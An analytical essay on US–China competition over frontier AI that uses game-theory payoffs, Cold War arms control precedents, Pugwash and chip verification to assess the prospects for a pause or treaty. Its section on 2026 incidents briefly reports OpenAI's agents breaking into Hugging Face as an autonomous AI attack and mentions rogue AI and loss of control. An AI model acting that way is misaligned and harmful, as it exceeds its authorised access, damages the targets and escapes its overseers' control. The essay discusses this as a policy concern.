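Political scientists call it a security dilemma when a state arms itself for defence and frightens its rival into arming too. Each side takes the other's response as proof that it was right to worry. Founders Pledge's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* applies the idea to two initially cautious countries. If one suspects that the other is close to deploying an unsafe system, it may skip its own tests to catch up. Its rival notices the hurry and speeds up as well, although neither wanted a race.

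Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gives two Cold War examples. In the 1950s, American experts believed there was a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. It turned out that when the rush began, the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had about forty. The second example counts more directly against the idea that one country can calm its rival by stopping first. When President Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons, Soviet officials thought the announcement was a trick and continued the largest biological weapons programme in history.

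Game theory helps separate two versions of the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to the think tank's own work in the 1950s, the police hold two partners in crime and invite each to betray the other. Each prisoner does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had kept quiet. Neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to keep quiet, since each gains by breaking it.

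In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either could catch a hare alone. Neither wants to leave as long as the other stays, but a hunter who doesn't trust his partner to stay will go after the hare. The outcome depends on what each expects of the other, so reassurance can work in a way that it can't in a prisoner's dilemma.

People who write about AI disagree about which game the US and China are playing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

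### A worked example

A example with invented numbers shows how the fear of catastrophe turns one game into the other. Suppose two equal states each choose to race or to restrain themselves. Without a catastrophe, each gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now suppose a catastrophe would reduce each state's payoff by L, and has a 10% chance of happening if only one state races and a 15% chance if both do. The table gives one state's expected payoff.

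| This state's choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 − 0.10L |
| Race | 5 − 0.10L | 2 − 0.15L |

If the other state holds back, racing is the better choice when 5 − 0.10L is more than 3, or when L is below 20. If the other state races, racing too is the better choice when L is below 40, because the expected loss from the extra 5% chance of catastrophe, 0.05L, is then less than the 2 points a state gains by not being left behind.

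When L is below 20, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. At an L of 10, both race and expect 0.5 each, though they would each get 3 if both held back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When L is between 20 and 40, each state does better by doing what the other does, as in the stag hunt. Above 40, each does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

The proposers are therefore right that if both states fear the catastrophe enough, the fear overrides the rivalry and neither has to trust the other. Weaker fear still makes up for some missing trust. In the stag hunt, a state should restrain itself if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above 40/L − 1. This threshold falls from 60% when L is 25 to about 33% when L is 30.

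Cooperation can break down when the two states disagree about L. Suppose one puts it at 30 and the other at 10. The less worried state races whatever the other does. Knowing this, the more worried state expects −3 from restraint and −2.5 from racing, so it races too. It would have kept to a deal with a partner as worried as itself. Raising its estimate of L to 50 would not produce a deal either, because it would then hold back alone while the other raced.

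Inspection is a good answer to this problem. If each state could see at once that the other was racing, and respond in kind, neither could expect to race alone. They would have to choose between restraining together and racing together, and even a state that put L at 10 would prefer joint restraint, worth 3, to a joint race, worth 0.5. This is why the detailed plans devote so much space to counting chips. But then inspection would be what stops the states from racing, which the shared threat was supposed to do. The answer also depends on the states being equal. A state that expected to win an open race might value one at 4 instead of 2, and it would want a deal only if it put L above about 7.

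In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model along these lines, in which one state can be ahead and a victory by a racing state brings a 15% chance of catastrophe. When the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and small leads matter a lot, their formulas imply that racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Both states then race unless the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other, and above that both pause. If the technology is less predictable, so that a sprint helps less, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

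The model also has a region that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", where the leading state pauses out of fear and the trailing state sees an opportunity. They assume throughout that the harm from a catastrophe is an objective quantity that both states know, and leave differing beliefs to future work. This is a large omission, because the example above fails when beliefs differ. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

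Roussel and colleagues offer evidence that the perceived cost is rising, including the 2023 letter on pausing AI, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Most of this comes from Western scientists, the Western public and governments that have since left office. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. Their affiliation is a reason to check the paper's reading of the evidence against what the US and Chinese leaderships have done, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

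### Climate change, COVID-19 and smallpox

Advocates of cooperation often point to earlier dangers that rivals faced together. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* mentions the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation. The US and China's record on climate and disease is less encouraging than such lists suggest.

The two governments at first cooperated well on climate. Barack Obama and Xi announced national targets together in November 2014, and both countries formally joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016. American officials later hoped to keep climate talks separate from their other disputes with China. In September 2021 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that this would not work, comparing climate cooperation to an oasis in a desert that would sooner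 or later dry up. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in the newsletter ChinaTalk that China suspended the climate talks, along with others, in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The threat from climate change had not lessened. The talks resumed that November, after Biden and Xi met in Bali.

Both countries nevertheless kept working to cut their own emissions. Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, eleven days after the suspension, and China installed more solar power in 2022 than in any earlier year. Each had its own reasons, such as jobs, cheap energy and cleaner air.

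Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, expects AI safety to work much the same way. He argues that each country will make its systems safer because its own security requires it, "regardless of what the other does", and that binding agreements would be a bonus. This seems right for testing and security. The argument is much weaker for a pause, because a country that stops training alone gives something up, whereas a solar farm is useful to China even if America builds none.

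COVID-19 is a better test of whether a shared threat overrides rivalry than climate change, which may have been too slow for leaders to feel threatened enough. The pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate. Scientists cooperated early on. A Chinese team published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and American companies began designing vaccines from it within days.

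The governments behaved much worse. In March a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the American army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". In July Trump gave notice that the US would leave the World Health Organization, which he accused China of controlling. China later refused to give the organization's visiting experts the raw data on its earliest cases.

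Two features of the pandemic help explain why it didn't override the rivalry between the US and China. Leaders could protect their own people without the rival's help, by closing borders and buying vaccines. The pandemic had also started in a particular place, so each government gained at home by blaming the other. Leaders might not be able to protect their people alone in an AI disaster, but they would still have a motive to shift blame. A runaway system would have come from a company in a particular country, and that country's government would have strong reasons to deny it.

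The eradication of smallpox is the best example for those who propose cooperation. In 1958, at the height of the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed that the world eradicate the disease. From 1967 an American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the World Health Organization's intensified campaign, which used large donations of Soviet vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the organization declared the disease eradicated.

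Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to give up anything it valued to help eradicate smallpox. Both had already eliminated the disease at home, so they contributed some money and vaccine, and success would spare them the expense of guarding against imported cases. Everyone could see from the case counts whether the campaign was working, and vaccinating its population gave a country no power over others.

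Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that the programme stockpiled smallpox by the ton. So the Soviet government was helping to eradicate the disease while preparing to use it in a war. It cooperated on eradication, which did not weaken its military, but refused to give up the virus as a weapon, even though an escape could have killed its own citizens.

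Frontier AI is more like a weapon than a disease, and it is also commercially valuable. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that the same model can advance research, create growth and help cause lethal harm. A limit on training would reduce each government's ability to do all three, whereas the smallpox campaign required governments to give up very little.

### What do the two leaderships fear more?

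Leaders rarely say whether they fear losing control of AI more than losing the race. Their speeches and decisions are imperfect evidence, but they suggest that neither government yet sees loss of control as the greater danger.

Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Around the Beijing summit in May 2026, Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy in Biden's White House, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Vice President Vance and other officials openly mocked AI safety when they took office. He thinks Anthropic's Mythos model changed their attitude by making a theoretical danger real. In June the administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security.

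That change is real, but it mainly concerns what enemies and criminals might do with AI. The Straits Times reports that after the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. He added that the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". Bessent clearly believes that AI is dangerous, but he attributes much of the danger to China, so racing looks to him like a solution. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

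Washington may be racing less hard than some accounts suggest. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race for survival. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, the US has less to fear from slowing down than its leaders suppose, but it could still provoke China into a race by preparing for one.

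Xi has said more than Trump about keeping control of AI. He devoted one of the four parts of his July speech in Shanghai to AI safety and asked countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In the same speech, he criticized "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint about American chip controls (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). An account linked to Chinese state television has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China.

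Speeches about controlling AI do not show how likely Chinese leaders think they are to lose control of it. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that in September 2025 people involved in Chinese policy told him loss of control was on the agenda, but they had not decided what to think of it. After Mythos, he heard conflicting reports. Some officials seemed shaken, and others regarded the model as one more cyber problem. Jordan Schneider, the host, added that talk of existential risk had spread far less in China than in Berkeley.

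Chinese researchers are paying more attention to frontier safety. Their monthly output of papers on the subject rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures Thorbecke cites from Concordia AI, a research group. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any model in the past year.

People who agree about the danger may still doubt that the two countries will cooperate against it. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety work, to rate twelve topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable. The former officials gave a better than even chance of progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found his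 respondents mostly through his own contacts, so the poll is only suggestive.

Sheehan calls trust between the two countries "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He would use talks to find out whether the other side understands a risk and has built anything to deal with it, since officials who know nothing about their rival's safety work will assume it is ignoring safety. Such talks would ease the security dilemma a little, but neither government could tell from them whether its rival had stopped developing AI.

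### Did the incidents of 2026 change minds?

Someone proposing cooperation could fairly reply that much of this evidence predates the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and autonomous AI attacks could no longer be called science fiction. Thorbecke calls the episode a warning shot that drew attention on both sides of the Pacific. Xiao finds it hopeful that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the attack. In September the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued that rogue AI incidents had made talks about loss of control urgent, though it told readers not to expect a treaty.

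The July incident cannot explain why Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, because they did so in May. Mythos is a more likely cause. Its skill at finding weaknesses in software alarmed officials, but a government could also want that ability for itself. September's incident channel looks more like a response to the July incident, since it is meant for events such as a runaway agent.

AI companies moved further than governments. Amodei cited the agents' attacks as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down, and OpenAI's chief scientist called in early September for "voluntary slowdowns" until the industry had common safety standards. By the end of November, neither government had offered to build less, and the US had tightened its chip rules.

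The incidents may have had so little effect on the race because they made AI look more useful as well as more dangerous. Agents that can break into a well-defended company could also break into an enemy's power grid. In the worked example, if such an incident convinced both states that racing alone was worth 8 instead of 5, L would have to exceed 50 instead of 20 before either state would hold back when the other did. If the incident also raised L from 15 to 30, both states would still race, although under the old payoffs that increase would have been enough for each to hold back if the other did.

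People also interpret incidents to fit what they already believe. The attack on Hugging Face came from an American company's agents, but Bessent spoke in November about Chinese models and cyberattacks. Xiao worries about a more dangerous misreading, in which one government mistakes a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliates before anyone knows what happened. A worse incident than July's might finally persuade both leaderships that they could lose control, but judging by what happened in 2020, they might well start by arguing over who was to blame.

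## What do the Cold War precedents show?

The United States and the Soviet Union aimed thousands of nuclear missiles at each other, yet they eventually limited the missiles and let inspectors count them. Proposers often cite this history when critics say that Washington and Beijing are too hostile to sign an AI treaty. It shows that enemies can accept binding limits on very powerful weapons. But the limits came after decades of failure and covered a technology that differs from AI in important ways, so it matters which parts of the history a proposal relies on.

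### Institutions borrowed from the nuclear age

Advocates of cooperation most often borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the 1968 NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear power.

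In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) adapts the IAEA and the NPT to AI. An International AI Agency would check that countries properly regulate their largest training runs. A Secure Chips Agreement would then allow only countries with certified rules to import the most advanced chips. Belfield would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then track chips from owner to owner and audit them at random. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

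The original institutions did not restrain the superpowers in this way. The NPT let five countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, keep their nuclear weapons, and it does not oblige them to accept the inspections it requires of everyone else. A faithful copy would therefore let the US and China keep building frontier AI while policing other countries. MIRI's draft and Plan A would bind the US and China themselves, so the bilateral treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent.

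Under Belfield's proposal, members would get access to chips, much as members of the NPT get access to civilian nuclear technology. The US now works hard to keep its best chips from China, and would have to reverse that policy to offer China the same bargain. The offer will also lose value as China learns to make better chips.

### Is it nostalgia?

The best-known essay to borrow from Cold War arms control in this way came from two veterans of nuclear diplomacy. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) called on Presidents Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers of AI face to face. Henry Kissinger was President Nixon's national security adviser when the US and the Soviet Union agreed their first limits on strategic arms, the long-range nuclear weapons aimed at each other's homelands. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote a classic study of the Cuban missile crisis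 and later worked at the Pentagon on the nuclear weapons left in former Soviet republics. One possible explanation for the borrowing is nostalgia among such veterans, who may hope for one more great negotiation.

Yet Kissinger and Allison argued that several ambitious proposals repeated ideas that had failed in the nuclear age because leading states would have to give up some sovereignty. Their examples were Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global governing body. By that standard, MIRI's draft and Plan A would fail too. Kissinger and Allison instead proposed a private conversation between the presidents and an advisory group of scientists from both countries, on the model of Track II. They left an agency like the IAEA for later.

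They also claim that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. This is slightly too strong, since Nixon renounced biological weapons, and in 1972 both superpowers gave up the right to defend their whole territory against missiles. But each still had nuclear missiles to deter an attack, so neither had to rely on the other's restraint to survive.

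Kissinger had earlier doubted that AI arms control was possible. MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019) reports that he expected countries to develop AI weapons in secret, because "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons".

Many other writers who use the precedents have no such career. Belfield is an academic at Cambridge, and Plan A's Daniel Kokotajlo came from OpenAI. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) analyzes which characteristics of AI make it hard to control and what governments could do now to improve the chances of later agreements. If anything, experience of real negotiations seems to make people more cautious, as it did the former officials in Kimmel's poll.

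Anyone who wants an AI treaty will naturally study nuclear arms control, because it is the best-documented case of rivals limiting their most dangerous technology. This is a simpler explanation than nostalgia, which explains little of why AI proposals borrow from arms control.

### Pugwash and the test ban

Advocates of unofficial dialogue often cite the Pugwash Conferences as a precedent. The first took place in July 1957 at the home of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met there, nominally as individuals, to discuss how to reduce the danger of nuclear war.

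The US, Britain and the Soviet Union were soon negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. A country could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but an underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismometer. The US therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders suspected the inspectors would be spies.

Science alone could not settle what test-detection instruments could detect or how to interpret their data. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes a technical conference in the late 1950s at which American and Soviet scientists split along national lines over both questions.

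The diplomats also failed to agree on inspections. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 Moscow offered three on-site inspections, while the US had suggested 20. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew the offer, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Two months later it walked out of the talks, after 353 meetings.

Pugwash held two conferences in England in 1962, which the physicist Freeman Dyson covered in *Pugwash 1962* (1962). At the second, in London that September, some Soviet and American scientists signed a statement in favour of "black boxes", sealed automatic seismic stations to be placed on each country's territory. The stations would record tremors without foreign staff, and the seals would keep the host country from tampering with the recordings. With better data, fewer tremors would look suspicious, so the US might need to send fewer inspectors.

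Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* reports that Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, credited Pugwash with a breakthrough.

Kennedy was much less enthusiastic in his own letters. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three sites for unmanned stations and described the black box as a British proposal that the US had accepted. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that he had heard it was a Soviet proposal. He wrote that the American scientists who signed the statement had spoken only for themselves and that none was a seismologist. The three sites were also outside the areas with the most earthquakes, where the stations would have been most useful. In another letter, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*,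 he added that the devices would leave the cause of some explosions in doubt, so inspectors would still have to visit.

In the test ban talks, Kennedy and Khrushchev had different accounts of how many inspections a year an American ambassador had mentioned. Khrushchev thought he had said two to four, while the ambassador told Kennedy he had said eight to ten. *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties* (Brac, 1984) reports that the US eventually came down to seven and the Soviet Union stayed at three.

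The negotiators then dropped the ban on underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each government could watch for those with its own instruments, so the treaty required neither the black boxes nor foreign inspectors. The US and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

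Founders Pledge acknowledges that nobody used the black boxes but argues that the idea helped move deadlocked talks forward. This is plausible, because Khrushchev had rejected all inspections a year earlier and now had something new to offer. But he himself wrote that the end of the Cuban missile crisis had made it possible to settle the "far simpler question" of tests. Scientists were also campaigning in public. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* describes an appeal for a test ban that the chemist Linus Pauling began in 1957 and 11,000 scientists joined within a few months.

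The solution the governments finally chose also predated the London statement. According to Time, the US had proposed a treaty in February 1960 that would begin by banning atmospheric tests, and Moscow had refused. The governments had known of a workable idea for three years but had lacked the will to accept it.

### How scientists reached Soviet leaders

Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists worried that a country with such defences would provoke its rival into building more missiles to overwhelm them. In a crisis, the defended country might also strike first, expecting to stop the rival's few surviving missiles. Some leading Soviet scientists did not accept this argument at first. Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, was sceptical in January 1964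 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans.

In *Unarmed Forces*, which Founders Pledge quotes at length, Cornell University political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that the concentration of power in Moscow helped such ideas reach the leaders of a closed state. The Politburo and the general secretary made the important decisions, so an idea that won the general secretary's support could overcome opposition from the military and the arms industry. Soviet scientists knew people close to the leadership and faced few competing voices.

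China's government also has a Politburo and a powerful general secretary, and Founders Pledge suggests that ideas could travel in a similar way under Xi. It rightly calls this a major uncertainty. Such a system may adopt a new idea quickly if the leader likes it, but if he doesn't, the idea has few other ways to be adopted.

Research discussed in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, a collection of reviews (Evangelista, Clavarino et al., 2019), shows that during the Cold War the Chinese government already controlled its Pugwash delegation to serve state interests, although scientists were supposed to attend as individuals. A delegate under such control can carry a message home but may have little freedom to be persuaded by it. The Americans were not fully independent either, since some kept in close touch with the White House, and the State Department sometimes restricted their contacts.

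Much of the evidence for Pugwash's influence comes from people with a reason to exaggerate it. Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders, wrote many of the works about it. Evangelista, who worked in the Moscow archives, considers a 1972 report by Millionshchikov particularly valuable. The report credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to several agreements, including the test ban and the NPT. Millionshchikov was well placed to know, but he wrote the report to justify continued Soviet government support for Pugwash.

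Founders Pledge warns that self-promotion makes some claims about unofficial dialogues hard to evaluate, but it still considers the evidence strong that Pugwash was a major forum for developments leading to the test ban. This is a much weaker claim than saying that Pugwash produced the treaty, though the two are easy to confuse when funders cite the case as a reason to pay for dialogue with China. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about Pugwash, call its impact on world politics "modest".

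### The proposals that failed

The first proposal to involve Moscow in controlling the atomic bomb came during the Second World War, before anyone had used the weapon. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the US and Britain to discuss the bomb with Stalin. President Roosevelt was interested, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Winston Churchill vetoed the idea and told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined".

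In 1946 the US government made an offer more ambitious than anything in today's AI plans. President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the United Nations to propose an international authority that would be the only owner of atomic weapons. The US would hand over its bombs and share its nuclear secrets, and every country would give up making atomic weapons or the material for them.

The order of these steps was the main difficulty. The US would keep its bombs until the system of control was working, and countries that broke the rules could not veto their punishment. Moscow would have had to open its territory to inspection and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had theirs. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan and wanted a ban on the weapons first. The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later.

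Plan A tries to avoid this problem by having both countries declare their chips and pause at the same time, and it promises China a tie. Baruch's plan also promised equality in the end, but Stalin would have had to trust the US in the meantime. China would have to do the same if American companies entered a pause with better models and more chips.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their strategic arms in 1972, 27 years after Hiroshima. By then they had built hydrogen bombs and missiles that could cross the world in half an hour. Their arsenals kept growing after the agreement and together passed 60,000 nuclear weapons before they began to shrink.

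People remember the treaties and forget the rejected proposals, which creates a selection effect. A treaty has a name, a signing ceremony and people who claim credit for it, while most failed plans interest only historians. Suppose governments accept five of every hundred arms control proposals. Anyone who studies only those five will find that each once looked unrealistic, and may conclude that unrealistic proposals have a good chance, even though the 95 that failed looked unrealistic too. Nobody has a complete list of nuclear proposals, so the success rate is unknown. The cases below are also a biased sample, because they are all famous.

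| Date | Proposal | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Bohr's approach to Stalin | Telling Moscow about the bomb | Churchill vetoed it |
| 1946 | Baruch Plan | An international authority that would own all atomic weapons | Moscow rejected it |
| 1955 | Open Skies | Letting the rival's aircraft photograph military sites | Moscow rejected it; 27 countries signed a treaty on the idea in 1992 |
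| 1958–1963 | Ban on all nuclear tests | Inspections of suspicious tremors | Talks failed; a treaty of 1996 has never entered into force |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Ending tests that others could detect from a distance | Signed |
| 1972 | First strategic arms agreements | Capping missile launchers and missile defences | Signed |
| 1986 | Reykjavik summit | Eliminating most or all nuclear weapons | Talks collapsed over missile defence |
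| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Destroying a class of missiles and admitting inspectors | Signed; the US withdrew in 2019 |

The United States and the Soviet Union could verify the agreements of 1963 and 1972 with satellites and other instruments, without entering each other's territory. Their inspectors began regular visits to each other's missile sites only after the 1987 treaty, more than forty years into the nuclear age. The detailed AI plans would require similar inspections at or near the start.

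Not all of the treaties have lasted, either. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* notes that in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which capped long-range nuclear weapons. It still argues that the logic of reciprocal restraint could make the AI race less dangerous.

### Where the analogy holds

Superpower arms control worked best when neither side expected to gain much from more weapons. At a panel on the 1962 Pugwash meeting, the biologist Matthew Meselson said the Soviets believed secrecy made up for America's larger number of missiles (Bevard 1962). Inspections would have taken away that protection. By 1969 each country could destroy the other even if the other struck first, so exact numbers mattered less. The US and China have no such balance in AI. The US is ahead and wants to stay there,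 while China has reason to hide its weaknesses or try to catch up before it negotiates.

The Soviet Union signed the test ban while it was still behind the United States, so parity was not essential to every agreement. But that treaty did not require either country to admit inspectors or stop developing weapons.

Nuclear negotiators could also count missile silos, which satellites can photograph. AI models are harder to count because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another in minutes. Kissinger and Allison considered this a serious obstacle, because important advances in AI happen in people's minds and laboratories. Even nuclear limits had a loophole, since the 1972 agreement capped missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries responded by putting several warheads on each missile. Better algorithms could weaken a limit on chips in the same way.

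Governments owned the nuclear arsenals, so a president who agreed to limit missiles could give orders to his own armed forces. Private companies lead AI development, and limiting training would require legal power over several of the world's richest companies. This looks like a smaller obstacle than the others, because international inspectors already visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But those plants can go on making fertilizer and plastics, while a training limit would restrict an AI company's main product.

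The commercial value of AI chips makes restraint expensive, because their owners lose money every day the chips stand idle. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, earn nothing, and the US spends more than $50 billion a year on them, according to Kissinger and Allison, so a treaty that removes some of them saves money.

AI is developing faster than nuclear weapons did. Kissinger and Allison thought this made lengthy negotiations impossible. If an AI agreement took as long as the first limits on strategic arms did, counting from the open letter of March 2023, the United States and China would sign it in 2050, whereas Plan A has them pausing in 2028 or 2029.

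### China and nuclear limits

Most people who propose cooperation compare China with the Soviet Union, but China has its own record on nuclear arms control. It did not sign the 1963 test ban and exploded its first bomb fourteen months later. It kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980, according to the Arms Control Association. In 1992 it joined the NPT as one of the five countries allowed to keep their nuclear weapons. In 2020 the first Trump administration invited China to join nuclear talks with Russia, but Beijing declined, arguing that its arsenal was far smaller. By public estimates, China had about 600 warheads in 2025 and the US had about 3,700 in its military stockpile.

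Kimmel thinks China now appears to be racing for nuclear parity because it does not want to negotiate from a weaker position. He considers this a better parallel for AI than the treaties Plan A cites. His reading fits the pattern in unofficial talks on nuclear weapons. A practitioner quoted by Founders Pledge says Chinese participants share much less than Americans, partly because of China's smaller arsenal and its policy of deliberate ambiguity. Meselson said much the same about the Soviets sixty years earlier.

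One difference in AI is that Chinese companies publish most of their models. But inspectors would mainly want to know how many chips a country has and what it is training now, which published models don't reveal.

China has made some nuclear commitments. It has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first and has urged other countries to promise the same. It also accepted the 2024 statement on human control. These pledges cover how it would use its weapons but don't limit how many it may build. An agreement on how AI is used would fit this pattern much better than a cap on training.

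Americans who propose a deal sometimes argue that it would suit China, because China would otherwise lose the race. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, object to a similar claim in American defence strategy, that a "decent peace" acceptable to China is possible. They argue that Washington cannot decide for China what is acceptable. Chinese leaders might well prefer an enforced tie to defeat, but their nuclear policy suggests they would rather try to catch up first.

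### Can anyone verify an AI agreement?

The reply to Kissinger and Allison's worry about counting is that frontier AI depends on physical things. Belfield argues that its huge buildings, costly chips and few suppliers make it reasonably comparable to nuclear energy. He counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each sensitive nuclear good on the international control lists, but only one to three for many steps in making advanced chips. The largest training runs would also be hard to hide. In 2024, he estimated that the largest one possible in 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

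Auditors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Belfield describes one method, in which the auditor sends a mathematical challenge to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer comes late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the work, which protects company secrets. The method suits a rule that chips must stand idle. It would help less in the first phase of Plan A, when companies may still run their existing models, because a chip that is busy for a permitted reason would also answer late.

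Among more recent proposals, the 2025 study *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds cameras and location devices, and Plan A adds searches of sales records. But no government has tried such a search on a rival, and much of the technology Plan A needs is not ready.

A high limit is easier to verify than a low one. Sixteen H100 chips would need about two years to reach the level that MIRI would ban, so roughly 390 could do it in a month. Those 390 chips would draw about half a megawatt, one ten-thousandth of the power that Belfield expects the largest training run of 2030 to use. Satellites can find a five-gigawatt site, but a few hundred chips would fit in an ordinary office building. The physical argument for verification is therefore strong for limits near the frontier and weak for a limit as low as MIRI's. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training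 spread over many sites, would weaken it further.

The two governments would also have to agree that the equipment works. American and Soviet scientists argued for years about what a seismometer could show, and seismometers are far simpler than tamper-proof devices inside a rival's data centres. Joint tests by American and Chinese engineers could begin before any treaty and would at least reveal where the two sides disagree.

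The test ban suggests another approach, which is to restrict only what each country can see for itself. For AI, that might be a cap on the size of single data centres, checked by satellite. Beijing and Washington would have to concede much less than they would under inspections. But companies might link several smaller sites and continue training out of sight, just as nuclear testing continued underground after 1963.

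## Why do philanthropic funders pay for US–China dialogue?

Several philanthropic funders pay for American and Chinese experts to meet and discuss AI's dangers, although neither a shared danger nor the Cold War record gives much reason to expect a binding AI agreement soon. The most active funders draw on effective altruism, a movement that directs money and careers to wherever it estimates they do the most good. Effective altruists reason that a project that will probably fail can be a better use of money than one that will probably succeed.

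### How effective altruists choose causes

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. It chose its focus areas for their "importance, neglectedness, and tractability". A problem is important if solving it would do a lot of good, neglected if few others are paying to solve it, and tractable if extra effort would bring a solution noticeably closer.

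Effective altruists often write this as a multiplication:

good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance here means the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that 1% more money would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase the money available.

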